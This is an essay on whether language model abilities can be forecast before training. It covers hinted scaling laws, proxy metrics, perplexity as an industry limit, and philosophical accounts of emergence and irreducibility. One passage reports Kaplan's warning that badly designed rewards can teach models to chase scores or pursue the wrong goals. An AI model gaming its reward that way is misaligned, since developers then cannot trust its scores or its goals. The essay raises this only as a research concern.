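With ordinary sampling, adding logits means multiplying the model's probability for each token by the teacher's probability raised to the power $H$, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher gives it 90%. The mixed probability of the right token is 25% at $H = 0.5$, 50% at $H = 1$, and 90% at $H = 2$.

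Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, even in models that scored near zero without one. With half the words of the solution visible, for example, every Delphi model above about $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs scored more than 7%. Larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at each strength. A stronger hint also had much the same effect as a larger model, which led van Adrichem and colleagues to fit one law to both:

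$$\text{accuracy}(C, H) = \max\bigl(F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(k_1C + k_2H + k_3)\bigr) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters for families whose models differ mainly in size. The sigmoid $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. $F$ is the flat score of models that cannot yet do the task, $A$ is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, and $B$ is the lower end of the S. The team fitted $F$, $A$, $B$ and the three $k$'s to the data.

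Because $C$ and $H$ are added together inside the sigmoid, a hint of a given strength has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If $k_2$ is four times $k_1$, raising $H$ by 0.25 has the same effect as training with ten times the compute. A model of $10^{20}$ FLOPs with a hint of strength 0.75 should then do about as well as a model of $10^{23}$ FLOPs with no hint. The researchers can estimate the ratio of $k_2$ to $k_1$ from the small models alone. For example, if a model of $10^{19}$ FLOPs with a hint of 0.5 matched a model of $10^{20}$ FLOPs with a hint of 0.25, that would suggest a ratio of four. To forecast how the large model will do without a hint, they put its compute into the fitted law and set $H$ to zero.

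The largest Delphi model, at $10^{23}$ FLOPs, got 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this to within 3 percentage points using logit mixing and only models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across the Delphi models and several other families on GSM8K, AIME and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions.

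### How much the hinted forecasts prove

The Delphi result is good evidence that a score can be predictable before it rises above the noise floor. But some of the success depended on averaging over three random seeds, which the researchers did at every Delphi budget except the largest. With averaging, logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points over nine forecasts that started from different sets of small models. With only the seeds from the original series, the average error was 10.2 points.

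Truncation and masking had a different weakness, because small models often could not use the help. No Delphi model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored above 12% under truncation, even when it saw the entire solution. For models with more than ten times the compute of those used in the fit, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high. Averaging the two beat the standard curve on the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons across all the families, but the errors may not cancel in other families.

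The main results also cover only selected comparisons, namely Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. They leave out Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on AIME, because the researchers excluded any pair of model family and test in which every model scored zero on the original test or every model scored above zero. When every model scores above zero, a standard curve has something to fit, so excluding those pairs concentrates the comparison on cases where hints can help most.

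Leaving out families that never score is harder to justify. The team considered those forecasts trivial, but a real forecaster cannot know in advance that the largest model will score zero. If a hinted law predicted 15% for such a family, that would be a false alarm, and the main results do not show how often this happens. All these forecasts were also for models that already existed, and the team chose the form of the law after plotting results from whole families. Publishing a forecast before the model is trained would be a harder test.

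The method requires a forecaster to start with a particular benchmark. Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem. Logit mixing requires a teacher that is much better at the benchmark and splits text into the same tokens. For Delphi, the researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and showed it the solutions as hints, so in practice they needed both a teacher and solutions. When they made teachers from models within the Qwen and Gemma families, the teachers tended to mention the hints in their answers, and the forecasts were poor. The method is hard to use for open research problems because nobody has found a solution to truncate.

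Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), a group led from the Mila institute in Montreal, also used expert solutions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had models read the solutions without answering anything, and recorded the models' predictions at every token, including how uncertain a model was and whether the expert's actual next token was among its top few guesses. They computed 80 statistics from these records and looked for combinations that predict test scores.

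On tests that had played no part in choosing it, the best combination of statistics ranked 18 reasoning models with an average rank correlation of 0.81 to their true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation for loss on general web text was 0.36. Patel and colleagues used early copies of a model to forecast the accuracy of later ones over an 18-fold range of compute, and their statistics roughly halved the error of other methods.

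How well abilities can be forecast depends a good deal on what is measured. A model's loss on good solutions is much more informative about how it will do in a mathematics olympiad than its loss on miscellaneous web pages, which contains little information. Even the loss on solutions may not be enough by itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank seven weak models, and on HLE the ranking was slightly worse than a random order.

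### Equal loss, equal ability

Loss is a much better guide when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data had equal ability at equal loss, even if they differed in size, architecture, hyperparameters or how they split text into tokens. Du and colleagues had already reported this for models of different sizes. Lourie and colleagues rely on the 2025 finding in their 2026 paper and checked it with their own two transformer designs. When they plotted scores on several easy tests against loss, the results for both designs fell on one curve.

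This helps explain why loss did so badly in the ranking by Patel and colleagues. Their 18 models came from six families, with different data and training after pretraining, so there was no reason to expect models with equal loss to be equally good.

Even with the same data, the rule is probably only approximate. The small Qwen models in the last section had nearly equal losses, but their MMLU scores fell into separate groups depending on the random seed. The check on the two transformer designs used tests on which small models already make progress, so it provides little evidence about abilities that only large models have.

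Where models with the same loss do have similar abilities, a developer can choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do, by picking the one that reaches any given loss with less compute. But if no model has yet reached a loss of 0.7 on some text, we know only that models at 0.7 will have similar abilities, not what those abilities will be.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

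In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use loss to compare their models and agree on limits. The document expresses loss, $L$, as perplexity, $e^L$, which is the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among. Pachocki suggested that companies commit not to go below certain values until they have better ways to understand and monitor what their models do.

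Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures on its internal code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Across the three models, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses.

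Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which developers reward a model for good answers and actions. That phase teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

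The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan compared the pretraining losses of several models with their scores on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

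GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and is less capable than o1 or o3, so a limit based on loss would have restricted it before either of them. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern limits on loss more than forecasts. He warns that companies could easily game such a limit, and that the limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity does not reflect advances outside pretraining. He says chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity.

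Forecasting abilities from loss alone has a serious problem, because abilities can change greatly while loss barely moves. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster who had known the whole loss curve in advance would have expected little change in abilities over that period, and would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

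Forecasters can try to account for training after pretraining by studying finished models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that only about 2% of models exceed. For $10^{24}$ FLOPs, this limit was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. They then tested limits estimated from older models on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the expected share. On the mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly exceeded the limit. Compute was therefore a fair guide to the best available score on most of these tests, but better training methods raised mathematics scores beyond what it had predicted.

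### Mythos and the tests nobody has written

Claude Mythos Preview shows how forecasting can fail outside a controlled experiment. Anthropic's researchers reported that its skill at attacking software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a forecaster could have known that all three were improving without knowing how well they would work together.

It is easy to exaggerate how surprising the hacking ability of the AI model Mythos was. A June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Whether it was much better at finding flaws in practice was less clear. People had already thought of hacking as a possible ability and had been measuring it, so someone who extended the trend would have expected models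 to reach this level, only later. Seven months is still a large error for people who have to repair their software before attackers get a similar model.

Hinted tests might improve forecasts of this kind. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attack and letting a weaker model finish it, though they have not tried this. The method could also save money, because each attempt would provide more information. They estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a simulated network attack, in a test from Britain's AI Security Institute, costs $3,000 to $5,000.

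A score forecast predicts how many of a given set of problems a future model will get right under a given marking rule. To forecast a new ability, such as carrying out a particular attack, someone first has to think of it and come up with problems that test it, and none of these methods does that. The loss law doesn't require a list of problems, but it forecasts only an average error. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's loss curve.

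Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says the company may not be testing for them today. According to OpenAI, the tests used at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, and most modern tests would have made little sense for the earlier models. A researcher in 2019 with a perfect scaling law for every benchmark then in use could have forecast when models would master those benchmarks, but not how they would perform on tests that nobody had yet written.

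## Is training the model the only way to find out what it will do?

Some things about a model can be predicted without training it. Researchers have predicted a large network's average loss, and sometimes a test score, from training runs that used a small fraction of the compute. But nobody knows how to get the network's final weights without training it, though nobody has shown that this is impossible.

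A trained ability would be weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense if the only way to derive it were to simulate the training. His definition fits training well. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) treats the weights as the parts of a system, the update procedure as the rule that changes them, and the training data as the system's surroundings. Unlike a simulation of a storm, which produces no rain, a simulation of a training run performs the same updates and produces the trained model, with real abilities such as addition.

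### Training that one can skip

Some training does have a shortcut. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the best value is 3, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, every update moves $w$ a tenth of the remaining way to 3, so after $t$ steps

$$w_t = 3 + 0.9^t\,(w_0 - 3)$$

If $w$ starts at 0, we can work out that it is about 2.985 after 50 steps without computing the 49 values in between.

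The formula works because the distance to 3 always shrinks by the same factor. If the model instead multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the size of each weight's update depends on the current value of the other. In a large network, an update can depend on all the other weights, which have just changed too. Stein and Raidl call this feedback, and explain that in natural systems it often prevents scientists from finding a formula for how the parts will behave, so they resort to simulation. But any method that reached the result with much less work would be a shortcut, even if it wasn't a formula.

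### What it would take to prove that there is no shortcut

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many simple processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome with much less work than running them. One of his favourite examples is rule 30, the cellular automaton whose rows the language models in an earlier section could not predict. Running rule 30 from one living cell to find the middle cell of row $n$ takes about $n^2$ cell updates. In 2019 Wolfram asked, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, whether anyone could find that cell in fewer than about $n$ operations, so at that point nobody had proved that rule 30 is irreducible.

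According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, mathematicians have proved a weaker result, that two neighbouring columns of rule 30 never settle into a repeating cycle. This doesn't rule out a shortcut. For example, the sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, … has a 1 at every square-numbered position and 0s elsewhere. It never settles into a cycle, but anyone can find its millionth term by checking whether a million is a square.

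Wolfram's idea also needs a more careful definition. A program that calculated every row of rule 30 with living and dead cells swapped would avoid all the real rows, but it would save no work. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, deals with this as follows. Let $f(n)$ be the state after $n$ steps:

- An enumerating program writes out $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n)$ in order.
- An approximation of it writes out $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ instead. A second program must be able to turn each $r_i$ into $f(i)$ in roughly the time that the fastest enumerating program spends on an average step.
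- The function $f$ is irreducible if every program that computes $f(n)$ works by way of such an approximation.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proved that no program can reach the $n$th state of a computationally irreducible process faster than by simulating it. Proving that a particular process is computationally irreducible is much harder, and in 2023 Zwirn described this as "currently out of reach" for every candidate he knew. He nevertheless explains emergence in general, from liquid water to consciousness, by the absence of shortcuts to simulation, but this explanation is still a conjecture.

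One of his candidates, Langton's ant, is easier to predict than it first looks. The ant walks on a grid of white and black squares, turning left on white and right on black and switching the colour of each square it leaves. On an empty grid, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a pattern of 104 steps for ever, building a straight road. Once the road is heading into empty squares, simple division is enough to work out where the ant will be at step one billion, though someone who had watched only the first 9,000 steps might have concluded that this required a simulation.

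No proof is known that training a realistic network is irreducible, though a famous theorem looks like one. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts how Blum and Rivest studied networks with two hidden threshold units and one output unit, the same shape as the XOR network. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make such a network classify a given list of examples correctly. A fast general method for deciding this would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems that seem hard, such as planning the shortest delivery route.

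But the theorem is about the hardest possible lists of examples, which may be nothing like real training data. It is also about whether perfect weights exist, while a developer wants to know which weights training will reach. And it rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) still listed as unproved.

Another obstacle to calling one particular training run irreducible is that the run stops. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that Wolfram's question makes sense for a single starting state, whereas ordinary complexity theory compares problems over many inputs. But Wolfram's question still requires the number of steps to grow without limit. For any finished run, there is a program that prints the final weights without doing any training. Nobody could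 have written that program beforehand, but because it exists, a proof of irreducibility would have to cover an endless series of longer or larger runs.

### Hard is not the same as irreducible

If people have long tried and failed to find a shortcut, that is some evidence that there isn't one, but it can mislead. The exponential time hypothesis held that computers can solve the hardest cases of certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). In October 2026, about 25 years after two computer scientists proposed it, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved it. OpenAI's disproof passed a computer check in Lean, a language for writing proofs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

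Mathematicians can prove that some precisely stated problems have no shortcut. A square table of numbers has a determinant and a permanent. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are $ad - bc$ and $ad + bc$. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products, and the only difference is that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. Nobody could have told from the two sums which one had a shortcut, but a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November that the permanent has no comparably efficient method using arithmetic operations.

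OpenAI also published a proof, with its main result formalised in Lean, of how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers has to grow with their size. Doubling the size multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, but by only about 4.8 with the best possible method, according to the proof. Training consists largely of such multiplications, so it might come to need less computation, but a developer would still have to go through every step.

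### One bit in one weight

Havlík doubts that anyone can deduce a network's abilities in advance. He compares networks with cellular automata. The only way to predict an automaton's state after $n$ steps is to simulate it, and he suggests that something similar might hold for training. He prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" for networks, because on this view one cannot infer their abilities "except by making them occur". He adds that the training data don't reveal the abilities either, since a network may miss some patterns in the data and learn others that nobody had noticed.

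The comparison is weaker than it looks because some automata, such as rule 15, have shortcuts, and nobody has proved that the others lack them. But Havlík also cites experimental evidence that changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect a trained network as much as replacing all its starting weights.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then repeated the training with everything identical except one weight in the first layer, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer could store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end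 of training, after 500 passes, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

To measure the effect properly, they trained 100 networks for each source of variation and held the other sources fixed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| All the starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
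| The order of the training data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Tiny differences in low-level arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |

Two networks typically disagreed on more than 1,000 of the 10,000 images, but the number they got right usually differed by only a few dozen. If two networks that are each 90% accurate made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on at least 18% of the images. These networks disagreed less than that, so they must have found many of the same images difficult.

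A small language model behaved similarly. Its perplexity stayed close to 75.5 (standard deviation about 0.2), but after a one-bit change, two copies disagreed about the most likely next word 17.7% of the time. In networks without a hidden layer, the change altered no answers. On handwritten digits, where the networks were over 99% accurate, it caused only about half as much disagreement as new starting weights did. Wider networks also disagreed less, though Summers and Dinneen could not tell whether this was due to their width or their higher accuracy. They did not test transformers.

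Even a full trial run may not be enough to predict a model's individual answers. A developer who trains the same network twice with ordinary software will get two networks that disagree on many images, unless the arithmetic matches to the last bit. Watching the start of training doesn't help much either. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 passes through the training data and only then let them differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start.

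Havlík needs more than sensitivity, though. Bedau names this kind of chaos as one source of weak emergence, but a chaotic process can have a shortcut. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with the rule $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 has become about 0.530 and a starting value of 0.52 about 0.996. Yet the formula

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

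gives both results directly. Weather forecasters suffer from chaos because they cannot measure the air exactly, whereas a developer has every starting weight in a file. What the one-bit experiment does show is that a rough approximation of the training won't predict individual answers.

### Do successful forecasts refute Havlík?

Researchers can infer something about a model's abilities before training it. The Stanford researchers who gave small models hints predicted a much larger model's score on math problems fairly closely, without using any of the larger model's results. Havlík himself reports that loss has followed smooth trends over more than six orders of magnitude.

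Havlík could reply that these forecasts are inductions. The researchers fitted a curve to small models and assumed that it would continue, though such curves sometimes bend. They didn't derive the score from the large model's code and data. He would be right, so a score can be both forecastable and weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, which concerns only derivations. But this supports a narrower claim than his, because a score inferred by induction has still been inferred.

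A different defence is that a ladder of small training runs is itself a simulation, at reduced size. Forecasters had to train something and watch abilities, or parts of abilities, occur in it, rather than forecast the score by reading the code. This too is partly right, just as an engineer who tests a model aircraft in a wind tunnel learns from real air. But in Bedau's sense the small runs simulate other systems, since they are not early stages of the large run and no known procedure turns their weights into the large model's weights. If investigators can use them to predict the large model's score with a small fraction of the compute, then that score has a practical shortcut, even if the small runs are called simulations.

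The two defences also don't fit together very well. If the small runs simulated the large one, the forecast would be a derivation rather than an induction. More accurately, researchers simulate the small models and then use induction to predict what the large one will do.

### Pressure and molecules

Physicists have long been able to predict a whole without predicting its parts. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and small errors about their positions grow so fast with each collision that nobody could say where one of them will be a second from now. The pressure is easy to predict:

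$$P = \frac{1}{3}\,\frac{N}{V}\,m\,\overline{v^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of molecules, $V$ the volume, $m$ the mass of one molecule and $\overline{v^2}$ the average of their squared speeds. If two molecules exchanged paths, the pressure would stay the same. The networks of Summers and Dinneen were a little like this, because their answers to individual images were unpredictable but their score was stable. Zwirn's earlier *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that whether a process is irreducible depends on how one represents the problem.

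In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws with the gas law and hoped for a deeper theory from which to derive them, in a passage that Havlík quotes. Researchers still lack such a theory for loss, so they get the constants in their formula by fitting small runs. Havlík's doubts about deriving the laws of heat from molecules have some basis, since the formula for pressure depends on the added assumption that molecules move equally in all directions. With that assumption, though, physicists can calculate pressure without tracking individual molecules.

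The comparison works best when a result averages over many small chance effects, and fails when a single one changes thousands of answers at once, as in the addition networks, where the random seed determined whether a network learned the skill. It can also fail when developers change the set-up. Stein and Raidl describe a network that learned when its starting weights were drawn from one bell curve but failed to learn when they were drawn from another that differed in a single parameter. They say such effects are usually very hard to anticipate before training.

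### What has a shortcut and what does not

| What one wants to know before training | Does anyone know a cheaper way than training the model? | Has anyone proved that there is none? |
|---|---|---|
| The final weights | Only for very simple models | No |
| The answer to one question | Not in general, though easy questions allow good guesses | No |
| The average loss | Yes, from well-tuned small runs with the same kind of data | No, and small runs already provide one |
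| The score on a named test | Sometimes, from small runs | No |
| The list of abilities | No | No, and the question is not yet precise enough |

The final weights are the best candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's strict sense. Every update depends on the ones before it, and nobody has found a way to skip them in a large network. This makes it reasonable to expect that the model has to be trained, but it does not prove that no shortcut exists.

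How well we can predict a single answer depends on the question. We can be fairly confident, without any calculation, that next year's leading model will answer "4" to "What is 2 + 2?". But if similar models answer a question differently, the result may depend on the last bit of one weight, and nobody knows a way to find it that takes less computation than an exact duplicate of the training run. Once the model is trained, finding the answer takes only one run of the model.

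Developers can forecast a large network's loss and test scores before training it, but as far as anyone knows, they can only get the exact values by training it. Strictly speaking, both may therefore be weakly emergent too. A developer deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a training run would care much more about whether the forecast is reliable than about whether it counts as a derivation. So far, forecasts of loss have been more reliable than forecasts of test scores.

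Training a model does not produce a list of its abilities, so the lack of a shortcut is only part of the problem. Bedau's definition applies to a definite property, such as "answers at least a quarter of these problems correctly". "Everything the model can do" is not a definite property until somebody specifies which tasks, prompts and scores count. A developer who trained an exact copy in advance would have every weight of the future model but would still have to think of what to test.

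## Does calling an ability emergent explain anything?

Calling an ability emergent explains very little on its own. Someone who learns that a model's skill at addition is emergent still doesn't know how the model carries digits, which sums it gets wrong, or what a larger model will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the word has this problem wherever it is used. His essay *The Futility of Emergence*, on the website Read the Sequences, points out that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, covers everything in the universe larger than a quark. A market crash fits this definition, but that doesn't explain why the market crashed.

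Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, but he objects to using the noun "emergence" as an explanation by itself. For example, physicists can say that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime because general relativity specifies how. Calling gravity "an arising phenomenon" would leave out the theory. People who call intelligence an emergent phenomenon often give no such model. They feel they have learned something, even though they can't predict anything they couldn't predict before.

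He suggests deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether anything changes. In "Three-digit addition is an emergent ability of this model", "emergent" might mean that smaller models lack the ability, and then deleting it removes a testable claim about those models. If it means that nobody programmed the ability, deleting it removes a reason not to search the source code for an adding routine. But if the speaker meant it to explain why the model can add, deleting it removes no explanation.

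### What the word can tell an investigator

DragonGod's *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergent" by comparing it with "recursive". Telling a programmer that quicksort, a method of sorting lists, is recursive doesn't explain how to write it, but does narrow the search. The reply argues that "emergent" also narrows the search for an explanation, because it means that a property comes from the interaction of the parts and that no part has it to any degree. By this definition, consciousness would not be an emergent property of the brain if a single neuron were slightly conscious.

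A commenter on the post replied that this definition covers too much. A human brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons does, so weighing more than a kilogram would be emergent. Requiring the new property to be of a different kind from those of the parts doesn't help much, because "a different kind" is about as vague as "emergent". Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 answer to such defences, that everyone who defends the word gives it a useful meaning, but a different one every time. This fairly describes research on language models, where Rogers and Luccioni counted at least four meanings.

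A better defence is that "emergent" describes what we know about an ability. We have good reason to think that the ability follows from the low-level facts, but we don't know how, like a student who has seen only the answers at the back of a textbook. An investigator therefore has reason to study the weights and the training data rather than look for an extra ingredient such as the vitalists' entelechy. "Magical" would suggest that there is such an ingredient, so it can't replace "emergent" here.

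Yudkowsky's main complaint still holds despite this defence. We have reason to think a route exists because a computer's outputs follow from its program, stored state and input, but that argument applies to every ability a network has. Calling one of them emergent adds only that nobody has found the route yet, which doesn't explain the ability. His worry about curiosity also still applies, since the label is useful only to people who go on treating the ability as unexplained.

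### The network or the speaker?

If calling an ability "emergent" means that an investigator can't trace how it arises, the word seems to describe the investigator. Chalmers took this view in a note he wrote as a graduate student in 1990 and later attached to his paper on strong and weak emergence. He wrote that emergence "is a psychological property" and that it depends partly on how interesting an observer finds the result and partly on how hard it is for that observer to deduce. His core examples were the Game of Life, evolution, connectionist networks, and a computer operating system that happens to overload when about 35 people are using it.

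He then looked for a definition to fit them. "Interesting, non-obvious consequences" was too broad, because the results of an ordinary business program are also non-obvious consequences of the computer's circuits. But there a programmer has supplied the complexity by arranging the circuits' work in an elaborate way. Chalmers thought that a network felt more like getting something for nothing, since simple units combined in simple ways produce complex behaviour. He also offered a broader definition, on which a property is emergent if it arises in a designed system without being one of the designer's goals. The number 35 in the operating system is an example, since nobody wrote it in.

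Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same text with the same random seed. One company only wants a program that predicts text, and later discovers that it can add. The other chose the text so that the network would learn to add. On the broader definition, the ability is emergent for the first company but not for the second, although the trained networks have the same weights. Chalmers would accept this, because he also treats goals as relative to an observer. The definition is a sensible account of how people use the word, but it doesn't explain how the network adds, because that explanation would have to be the same for both companies.

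The opposite view comes from Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* There he describes weak emergence as incompressible explanation. An explanation is incompressible if no shorter one is true, complete and accurate and avoids what he calls "crawling the causal web", which means following the small causes one after another. He answers three reasons for thinking that this kind of emergence is only mental:

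- Genuine emergence would involve wholes that push their parts around in some irreducible way, and anything less is only about what we know.
- People call something emergent because they are ignorant of its ordinary explanation.
- An explanation that seems complex to humans might not seem complex to other minds.

Bedau's answer to all of them is that weak emergence is a complex pattern in how small causes combine, which exists in nature regardless of who observes it and needs no new forces. If there is no shortcut through the causes, a cleverer mind can't find one either. This answers the worry about human minds better than the worry about ignorance, because nobody can prove that a large training run has no shortcut. The concept may describe the network, but people who apply it are mostly reporting that they have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

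His definition also needs a clear line between simulation and other ways of deriving a result. In his main example, the R pentomino, running the Game of Life for 1,103 steps shows what the grid looks like then, but no run, however long, can show that the pattern will never grow again. Showing that also takes ordinary reasoning from the fact that the remaining pieces are blocks that never change, lines of three that flip back and forth, and gliders flying off into empty space.

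What counts as following every step also depends on how one divides up the system, and Bedau allows the division to change with our interests. In a training run, the parts could be single weights or whole layers, and a step could be one update or one pass through the data. The definition also has to exclude trivial derivations. Anyone who accepts the premise "if the grid starts with an R pentomino, growth is bounded" can derive bounded growth in one line. The natural way to exclude such premises is to require some independent reason for believing them, but then the definition again refers to the speaker, because it mentions what somebody has reason to believe.

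Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, think Bedau's concept of weak emergence relies so heavily on complexity that it may add nothing beyond complexity. They also think it fits poorly with the systems that people most want to call emergent, because these usually have high-level regularities. Gliders move diagonally at a fixed speed, and an ant's caste gives a fair idea of what it will do. Such regularities let us predict without simulating, so they look like the shortcuts that Bedau rules out. If they count as shortcuts, weak emergence applies mainly to chaotic systems that have no interesting high-level structure.

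Thorén and Gerlee avoid this problem by asking whether anyone could derive the high-level rule itself without simulation, rather than whether the rule is useful once we have it. This works quite well for neural networks. A scaling law predicts a large model's loss without tracking any of its weights, but researchers found the law by training models. On their proposal, the law would count as emergent until somebody derives it from the training procedure.

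*Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) is a formal account of emergence that tries to include both the observer and the system. Abrahão and Zenil treat an observer as a system that can compute and has a formal theory. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, to measure the information in a system's behaviour that the observer cannot get from the theory. They prove that this amount depends on the observer's theory, but not in any important way on the programming language, the method of measurement or errors in observing. They also prove that some systems produce new information so fast that every observer's theory eventually fails.

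The account explains how a phenomenon can be emergent for one person and a routine calculation for another, but it doesn't fit surprised developers well. By this measure, as with AlphaZero, a trained network contains almost nothing new for a developer who already has the training code, data and seed, however much it surprises them. Epiplexity fits the developer's situation better because it assumes the observer has limited computation. Also, a guarantee about what eventually happens in a system that runs forever doesn't apply to a training run that has finished.

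### A simpler description that predicts

Like Yudkowsky, Krakauer and colleagues object to how people use the word "emergent", but they would keep it for cases where someone can identify a few high-level quantities that predict what the system does without tracking its lower-level details. Economists do this, imperfectly, when they forecast a recession from interest rates and unemployment without following every household. In a neural network, the quantities have to describe something inside the network that produces the ability, and even a sudden rise in a test score can't establish that they do.

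This is nearly the reverse of Bedau's requirement. His emergent properties have no shortcut, whereas for Krakauer and colleagues a shortcut is the reason to call something emergent. An ability with a short, accurate high-level description would pass their test but might fail his because of that description. Their standard is more useful to anyone who wants an explanation, because meeting it requires having at least part of one.

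They list several sorts of evidence that would support a claim:

- The inside of the system reorganises as it grows, in a way that permits a simpler description.
- It goes through a sharp transition with the same result.
- It forms a compressed internal model and uses it.
- It develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- It uses what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

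Such claims are hard to judge for language models because so much information goes into training them. In water, identical molecules produce collective behaviour through simple interactions, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence. Training a language model instead adjusts each weight individually to fit a huge amount of human writing, which they call "knowledge-in". If that writing contains a good description of the world, a large enough network could copy its regularities one by one without forming a simpler description of its own. So Chalmers's feeling of getting something for nothing is misplaced here.

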